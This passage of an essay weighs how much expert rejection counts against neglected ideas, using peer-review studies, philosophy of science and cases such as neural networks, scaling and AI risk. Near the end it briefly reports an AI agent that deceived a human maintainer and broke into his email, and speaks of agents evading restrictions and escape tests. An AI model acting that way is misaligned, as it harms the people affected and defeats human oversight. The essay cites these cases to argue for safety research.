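The invented experts at the start of this section had a ratio of 0.22, so they were about as good as real ecology editors before review. With a base rate of 5 per cent, a ratio of 0.41 would leave a rejected paper with a 2.1 per cent chance. The true ratios are probably somewhat closer to 1, because a paper that moves down to a less prominent journal may get fewer citations for that reason alone, which makes the rejection look wiser than it was. The survey also missed papers that never appeared in an indexed journal. But if those papers were the poorest, leaving them out would tend to make editors look worse.

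Machine learning reviewers seem to be less reliable, at least with good work. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the programme of the 2014 NeurIPS conference, had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, and each accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence looked up what had happened to all of that year's submissions. Reviewers' scores had no relation to later citations among the accepted papers, and only a weak correlation (0.22) among the rejected ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They conclude that the process identified poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones.

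Papers with higher review scores at ICML 2023, another leading conference, tended to be cited more, but the most cited papers did not get the highest scores. According to *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), authors' rankings of their own submissions were a better guide to later citations. The two most cited papers had middling scores before their authors replied to the reviewers, but their authors had ranked each first among their own submissions. This gives some support to people who trust researchers' convictions about their own work. But these authors were comparing their own papers with one another, which is much easier than comparing a favourite idea with a rival's.

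Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025 to a third conference, ICLR, which publishes its reviews. Huang measured each submission's disruption, meaning how far the papers that built on it departed from the earlier work it drew on. Reviewers' scores had practically no correlation with disruption, and accepted and rejected papers had almost the same average disruption.

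Taken at face value, that is a likelihood ratio of about 1, which supports a modest version of the argument. When an idea would change its field if right, rejection by machine learning reviewers may be almost no evidence against it. However, Huang could calculate the measure for only 62 per cent of the submissions, and those missing from the citation records were mostly rejected papers that their authors never posted elsewhere. If most of these were weak, the reviewers were better than they look. A disruptive paper can also be wrong. And a ratio of 1 only leaves an idea at its base rate, which must be far below 5 per cent for ideas that transform a field.

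### Experts who didn't look

Rejection by reviewers at least implies that someone read the paper. Experts dismiss many ideas without examining them, and these dismissals should count as weaker evidence against an idea, because experts would ignore true and false ideas about equally often.

In *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), Alexander separates serious contrarians from cranks by whether experts have neglected their claims or examined and rejected them. When he became interested in AI risk around 2007, people told him that no legitimate AI expert was worried. He found that this was mostly true, but that no expert was specifically unworried either, since the subject wasn't their area. By contrast, experts had investigated the claim that vaccines cause autism and rejected it. He noticed that serious contrarians tend to be met with boredom, while creationists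 and opponents of vaccines face loud and detailed opposition.

The distinction is reasonable, though Alexander concedes that boredom isn't a great guide, because some obvious cranks bore experts too. It fits Krueger's experience in Montreal, where most of his colleagues hadn't thought about extinction. By 2015 it no longer fitted Ng and LeCun, who had given reasons. Neural networks don't fit it very well either, because the idea turned out to be right even though experts had examined and rejected it. Minsky and Papert wrote a whole book about them, and in the 1990s many researchers had tried them and been disappointed.

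Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence if they copied their opinions from one another. Dellsén therefore argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a layperson should often trust a large majority with a few dissenters more than complete agreement. In his example, 100 experts judge a theory, and the layperson already knows that at least 51 accept it. If the other 49 think for themselves, each has a 90 per cent chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. Even if the theory is true, the chance that all 49 accept it is only about 0.6 per cent.

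So when all 100 agree, the layperson should begin to suspect that some of them just followed the majority, in which case those opinions add nothing. The layperson in the example initially gives this possibility only a 1 per cent chance, but that is enough to make support for the theory greatest when 95 of the 100 accept it. Agreement by all 100 supports it about as much as agreement by 86.

In the early twentieth century, for example, the eminent French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation called N-rays. N-rays don't exist, but several of his colleagues then reported seeing them too, and French physicists widely accepted them.

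Dellsén's exact figures depend on the probabilities he chose, and he says the conclusion doesn't apply where experts could hardly be mistaken, as with the shape of the Earth, or where the layperson knows something important that the experts don't. But it does count against the common argument, in debates about neglected ideas, that a few distinguished dissenters are a sign of a shaky consensus, since we should expect a few dissenters even when most experts are right and have thought for themselves.

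That advice would have misled someone in 2000. The persistence of Hinton, LeCun and Bengio would have suggested that everyone else's low opinion of neural networks was honest and so probably correct. A good rule can fail in a particular case, but there was also some evidence that researchers were copying each other's opinions. Bengio remembered the reason as "We don't do neural nets anymore", which sounds more like a custom than a finding. LeCun makes the same charge against today's AI companies when he complains about a herd.

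Dellsén's argument matters less for the present disputes because it depends on an overwhelming majority. About three quarters of respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling would lead to general intelligence, and AI researchers are divided about extinction.

### Ideas that resemble neural networks

The best reply to this arithmetic is that it uses the wrong comparison, because neural networks weren't a typical dismissed idea. They could already read cheques. Their supporters knew that a lack of data and computing power was holding the networks back, and both were getting cheaper. From 2010 there was also a cheap public test that anyone could enter. A defender of another neglected idea can argue that it belongs with ideas like this, and that the 5 per cent figure applies to the ideas of cranks.

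This is a good reply, because a base rate depends on the class of cases used, and a better class gives a better estimate. Suppose that 30 per cent of ideas with working demonstrations and a shrinking obstacle are correct. If experts still dismiss 20 per cent of the correct ones and 90 per cent of the wrong ones, a dismissed idea of this kind has an 8.7 per cent chance of being correct. Adding neural networks as one extra case, as before, raises that chance to 11.5 per cent. If experts instead dismissed 60 per cent of the correct ones, the chance would be 22 per cent.

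These chances are much higher, and high enough to make an idea worth investigating. But most of the increase comes from the idea's own features. The demonstrations and the shrinking obstacle raised the chance from 1.2 to 8.7 per cent, while the history of neural networks added less than three percentage points. Someone who can point to those features therefore has little need to cite the history.

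There is also a danger of choosing the features to suit the conclusion. Neural networks had many other properties, such as a resemblance to the brain and a small band of loyal supporters, and anyone can find some property that their own idea shares. So each feature needs a reason behind it:

- A working demonstration is direct evidence, though a limited one. The hand-built chess and vision programs in Sutton's essay worked too, and then stopped improving.
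- A shrinking obstacle explains why an idea's past failures needn't continue. It has to be an obstacle that people can measure, or the excuse will serve for any failure.
- A cheap public test doesn't make an idea more likely to be right. It makes a mistake about the idea short-lived, and if the idea keeps losing, its supporters have to accept that as well.

Neural networks had only the first two features in 1998. They gained the third with the first ImageNet competition, and the leading opponents conceded about two years later, after AlexNet. This suggests that ideas with all three features don't stay neglected for long, so an idea neglected for many years probably lacks at least one.

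| Idea | Working demonstrations | A shrinking obstacle | A cheap public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks in 1998 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neural networks in 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scaling in 2026 | Many | Partly | Public but expensive |
| World models in 2026 | Few | Unclear | Not yet |
| Neurosymbolic AI in 2026 | Yes | Possibly | Yes, with mixed results |
| AI risk in 2026 | Of the mechanism only | Yes | No |

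Scaling comes closest to the pattern of 2011 and is also the least neglected of the four. Its supporters can point to proofs and programs that models have produced. Computing power is still growing, though each further improvement takes many times more of it. There are many tests for tasks with checkable answers, though only rich companies can enter a new large model. There is no agreed test for the claim that scaling will reach general intelligence, which is the claim the surveyed researchers doubted.

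World models are the hardest to classify. Their main obstacle is an encoder that gives everything the same description, which cheaper chips alone won't fix. So far, their clearest link to the neural networks of the 1990s is LeCun's involvement in both, and he has not had a result with world models like AlexNet's. His company now has the money to pursue one, and his own deadlines give the public a way to judge its progress.

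Neurosymbolic AI has real demonstrations, including the Tufts robot and the silver-medal mathematics systems of 2024. One old obstacle was that people had to write the symbolic part by hand. Language models can now write programs, though supporters of scaling would credit the networks for that. Neural networks kept winning at image recognition after 2012, whereas the hybrids' success at the Mathematical Olympiad lasted only a year before a model working in ordinary language did better. That doesn't refute the neurosymbolic approach, but its supporters can't say that the field has denied it a fair test.

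AI risk matches the pattern in one important way. In 2015 the usual reason for not worrying was that machines weren't capable enough to be dangerous, and their capabilities have been growing fast. Demonstrations, such as the agent that deceived a human maintainer and broke into his email, now show that a machine may work around human oversight. That is a step in the argument, but it doesn't show that a machine could take over or that people would fail to stop it.

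Warnings about AI risk have not been tested as decisively as neural networks were. Researchers can check in an evaluation whether a model tries to escape its restrictions, but that won't settle whether a much more capable one would cause a catastrophe. The success of neural networks also can't show how often warnings of this kind come true. Past warnings about dangerous technologies would be a better comparison, including Szilard's warning about the nuclear chain reaction and all the predicted disasters that never happened.

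## Believing a neglected idea and paying to test it

A dismissed idea with a 3.4 per cent chance of being right is probably wrong, but it may still be worth testing. In 1977 the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Scientists accept a theory when they treat it as true, and pursue it when they work on it, for example by making it more precise, applying it to new problems or testing its predictions. Laudan argued that different standards apply to each, so a scientist can reasonably spend years on a theory she doesn't accept.

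Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, illustrates the distinction with stomach ulcers. In 1980 doctors agreed that ulcers were caused by excess acid, which they often attributed to stress. Treatments based on this theory worked reasonably well, and a well-known 1954 study suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robert Warren had some promising results that pointed to bacteria, but most of the evidence was against the idea. They pursued it anyway and eventually won a Nobel Prize for it. Fleisher argues that pursuing the idea was rational when they started, before anyone had good reason to believe it.

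He also points out that some reasons to pursue a theory, such as its being easy to test, are hardly reasons to believe it. Most testable theories are false, but researchers still learn something from testing a false one.

The neglect of neural networks is better evidence about whether to pursue a neglected idea than about whether to believe it. It is one more case of experts missing a correct idea, so it should only slightly raise anyone's estimate of the chance that the next dismissed idea is correct. But whether an idea is worth pursuing also depends on what the work costs and what success would be worth. A few research groups with modest funding kept working on neural networks, and their work became the basis of modern AI. The episode also shows that experts can be right about what works now and still be wrong to discourage the alternative. Still, the full cost of pursuing neglected ideas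 includes the money spent on all the ones that came to nothing.

Laudan argued that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is solving problems faster than any of its rivals. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (Von Eckardt, 1990) criticises this rule, and the history of neural networks suggests one difficulty with it. Around 2000 the rival methods were probably progressing faster, so the rule gave nobody a reason to work on neural networks when they most needed supporters.

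### The arithmetic of a long shot

Suppose an idea has a 3.4 per cent chance of being right, and success would be worth 100 times the cost of testing it. The expected return is 0.034 × 100, or 3.4 times the cost, although the test will fail about 29 times in 30. Someone who funds ten such ideas has a 71 per cent chance of getting no successes, but funding a hundred lowers that chance to about 3 per cent and can be expected to produce three or four successes.

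The result depends heavily on the assumption that success is worth 100 times the cost. If it were worth only 25 times the cost, the expected return would be 0.85 times the cost, and the test would lose money on average. At 100 times, testing even an idea with a 1.2 per cent chance would return slightly more than it cost on average. So the value of success matters as much as the experts' record, and an idea's supporters can easily exaggerate that value.

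The calculation also assumes that a correct idea will pass its test, but Norvig's early network failed on a slow computer. If a correct idea has only a one in five chance of passing on the machines available, the expected return falls from 3.4 to 0.68 times the cost. So an idea that has lost the hardware lottery may be correct but not yet worth a large test. It may be better to keep a few people working on it and try again when the machines improve.

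A more serious problem is that too many ideas pass. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, distinguish between whether an idea is worth pursuing at all and whether it is a better use of resources than the alternatives. The figure of 3.4 can be used to answer only the first question. In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, experts who missed 60 per cent of the correct ones dismissed 885 ideas. If each had the same prize and cost, all 885 would pass, and a funder with enough money for twenty would have no way to choose among them.

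Working demonstrations and a shrinking obstacle can help a funder choose among neglected ideas. An idea is also a better investment if a negative result would settle a question. Duerr and Fischer give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists expected to learn a great deal whether or not they found the Higgs boson.

A funder could spend the same money on popular ideas. Those experts also let through 115 ideas, of which 20, or about 17 per cent, were correct. At the same prize and cost, a popular idea therefore has an expected return of about 17 times the cost. A funder who compared only these averages would never support a neglected idea. The best reason to support one is that a popular idea may already have so many people working on it that one more adds very little.

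### Why a field should divide its work

The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual chemist the better chance. Because the chemists are all rational, they all choose it, and they still haven't found the structure.

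Kitcher thinks Laudan's distinction doesn't solve this on its own. A scientist who cares only about having true beliefs herself should both believe and pursue the better-supported theory, because working on a theory that is probably false is likely to lead her to more falsehoods. She has reason to work on the less promising theory once she wants the whole community to succeed and considers what everyone else is doing.

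In one version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it is

$$p\left(1-e^{-kn}\right)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. The first few people make the most difference. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one method will deliver the answer. If there are *N* chemists, *p*<sub>1</sub> is the figure for crystallography and *p*<sub>2</sub> is the figure for model-building, the best number to assign to crystallography is

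$$n=\frac{kN+\ln p_1-\ln p_2}{2k}$$

Suppose there are 100 chemists, *k* is 0.05 and *p*<sub>1</sub> is 60 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how much difference the split makes:

| Model-building's chance with unlimited effort | Best number of model-builders | Chance of success if everyone uses crystallography | Chance of success with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43 | 59.6% | 83.0% |
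| 3% | 20 | 59.6% | 60.8% |

Even when model-building is unlikely to succeed, a fifth of the chemists should work on it, because they would add little to crystallography. But they raise the overall chance of success by only about one percentage point. That gain is worthwhile if the molecule is important enough, though it is a much weaker case for neglected ideas than one might infer from assigning a fifth of the chemists to model-building.

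Kitcher also claims, more surprisingly, that selfish scientists may divide the work better than high-minded ones. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. Then a crowded method becomes less attractive, so some people will switch. With the figures in the table's top row, 28 chemists end up building models, and the community's chance of success is 81 per cent, close to the best possible.

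The prize gives no chemist a reason to switch to the long shot, because a lone model-builder would have about a 0.15 per cent chance of winning it, compared with 0.6 per cent for each of the 100 chemists using crystallography. This suggests that competition can spread researchers across several good bets and still leave nobody working on the long shots, which is one way to understand LeCun's complaint about a research herd. Somebody who isn't chasing the prize has to pay for the long shots, as Newell wanted his department to do for neural networks.

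Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until a critical mass of people work on them. One researcher who switches to such a method alone achieves little, but a laboratory director who switches and brings students along may provide that critical mass. Hinton and his allies, who had students and Canadian funding, were closer to the director's position than to that of a researcher switching alone.

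Real funders don't know *p* or *k*, and Kitcher's model of the chemists assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. This assumption was roughly true of image recognition once ImageNet existed, but it is much less true of claims about general intelligence.

### Would it help to share less?

Researchers can also abandon a good idea because they all see the same bad results. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment. They already know how well the old treatment works, so only trials of the new one can show which is better. The new one is better, but they don't know that.

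1. The researchers start out giving the new treatment a 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent chance of being better. Each uses the treatment that she thinks is better, so only the last two try the new one.
2. Both get slightly discouraging results. Such a result has a 40 per cent chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse.
3. All four see both results and update by Bayes' rule. Each result multiplies the odds by 40/60, so together they multiply them by 4/9. The most optimistic researcher falls from 66 to 46 per cent.
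4. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tries it again, and no further evidence can correct the mistake.

The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her confidence would have fallen to about 56 per cent and she would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds. In some, every researcher saw everyone's results. In others, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only the results of her two neighbours. The rings settled on the better treatment more often, because a run of unlucky results didn't discourage everyone at once. They also took much longer, because good results also spread slowly.

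This is weak support for protecting a neglected idea from the opinion of the wider field. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit mostly disappeared. Zollman's treatments worked 50 and 50.1 per cent of the time. With ten researchers each making 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and zero when it worked 52.5 per cent of the time.

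Larger groups also had little to gain from sharing less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original treatments, full sharing led to the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. Researchers in the ring always reached it, but took 1,977 rounds. Sharing less helped noticeably only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time and the options were almost equally good.

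Machine learning in the late 1990s met some of these conditions, since its datasets were small and its methods performed about equally well. But the field was large, and the model leaves out the most important fact about neural networks, which is that they improved as computers got faster, something researchers could not have brought about by hiding disappointing results.

Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies that let everyone go on sharing everything. A community can require more data before it gives up on a theory, or include some stubborn people who keep investigating the less promising option. Rosenstock and colleagues also note that all the models they discuss support Zollman's broader point that a community needs a period of diverse opinion before it settles. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio provided that diversity by being stubborn, and they needed jobs and funding to do it.

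### How far to tolerate fringe theories

In *Fringe Theories* (2024), Laura Gradowski argues for extending this patience to ideas far less respectable than neural networks. The tolerance she argues for means letting people pursue a theory without interference, and doesn't require believing it. Her evidence is a series of theories that scientists ridiculed and later accepted. In the nineteenth century, for example, biologists dismissed the idea that birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field. Later experiments seemed to prove the biologists right, and nobody could explain how such a sense would work. Then in 1966 Wolfgang Wiltschko and Friedrich Merkel used electric coils to change the magnetic field around some robins, and the birds tried to migrate in a different direction.

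Neural networks were never fringe in her sense, since she measures this partly by a theory's absence from the field's journals. But her argument has the same weakness as the argument from their neglect, because she collects examples of fringe theories that succeeded. She concedes that most fringe theories seem to fail, but replies that we can learn little from failure when scientists refuse to investigate. That is fair for unexamined ideas, but not for ones that researchers have investigated and rejected.

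The strongest objection is that taking a neglected idea seriously can cause harm. In South Africa, Thabo Mbeki's government took seriously the theory that HIV doesn't cause AIDS. Gradowski cites mainstream accounts that antiretroviral drugs might have saved hundreds of thousands of lives if it had not. She answers that people confuse tolerating an idea with believing it, but she admits that tolerance can lead to belief, as it did with Mbeki.

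Laudan's distinction gives her a partial defence. A few laboratories could have studied other possible causes of AIDS while the government went on supplying the drugs. The disaster came from basing policy on the theory. But governments and patients don't always separate testing a theory from believing it, and when a mistake could kill people, researchers have good reason to say loudly that a theory is probably false.

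Gradowski answers the objection that tolerance wastes money by saying that fringe researchers usually pay their own way. If so, leaving them alone costs little, but this doesn't show that anyone should fund them. She also doubts that anyone can reliably tell promising fringe theories from unpromising ones, so her case for tolerance doesn't help a funder who has to choose between them. Neural network research needed funding as well as tolerance, because somebody had to pay for students and computers.

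### Research and precaution on AI risk

The argument from neglect is most useful to AI risk advocates when they ask for research. Someone who gives a catastrophe only a 5 per cent chance, as the median researcher did in the 2023 survey, can still want people to study how to prevent it, much as Newell wanted someone working on neural networks.

The benefit of research is how much it reduces the danger, which may be much less than the danger itself. Suppose a programme would lower the chance of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 4.95 per cent. That is a reduction of 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000, so the programme is worth its cost if the catastrophe would be more than 2,000 times as bad as losing the money. Human extinction easily meets that condition for any realistic research budget. Ng's objection in 2015 amounted to saying that the reduction would be close to zero, because nobody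 yet knew what to work on. That objection is harder to make now that researchers can study agents that deceive people and evade restrictions.

The same reasoning supports cheap precautions, such as testing models before release and sealing the environments agents run in. These are useful even if the danger is much smaller than advocates fear.

Stopping the development of more capable AI for years would delay medical and scientific advances as well as profits, and it might fail if some countries or companies carried on. The neglect of neural networks doesn't show whether models pursue goals that nobody gave them, whether human oversight keeps working as models become more capable, or whether a halt would make a catastrophe less likely. Advocates need evidence on all three questions to justify a halt.

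Because nobody could undo an extinction, advocates needn't wait for conclusive evidence. But they need some evidence, or any imaginable catastrophe would justify any sacrifice. One sensible response is to use the cheap research to decide in advance which findings would justify a halt, and to prepare for one.

Some critics object even to the modest version because they think attention to unlikely disasters displaces attention to harms that are already happening, such as the job losses that worried Ng. This is a reasonable objection when the same people must choose between the two. A legislature may have time for only one AI bill, and politicians may prefer to address a dramatic future danger rather than a present problem that is expensive to fix.

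But research on controlling AI agents doesn't always compete with work on present harms. The money for it wouldn't necessarily have gone to unemployed workers, and some of the research deals with present harms anyway. The agent that broke into a software maintainer's email had already harmed someone, so learning how to prevent this is worthwhile even for a person who thinks an AI takeover is impossible. Where the two do compete, the fact that a harm is already happening is a reason to deal with it first, but its size and how much the money would reduce it also matter.
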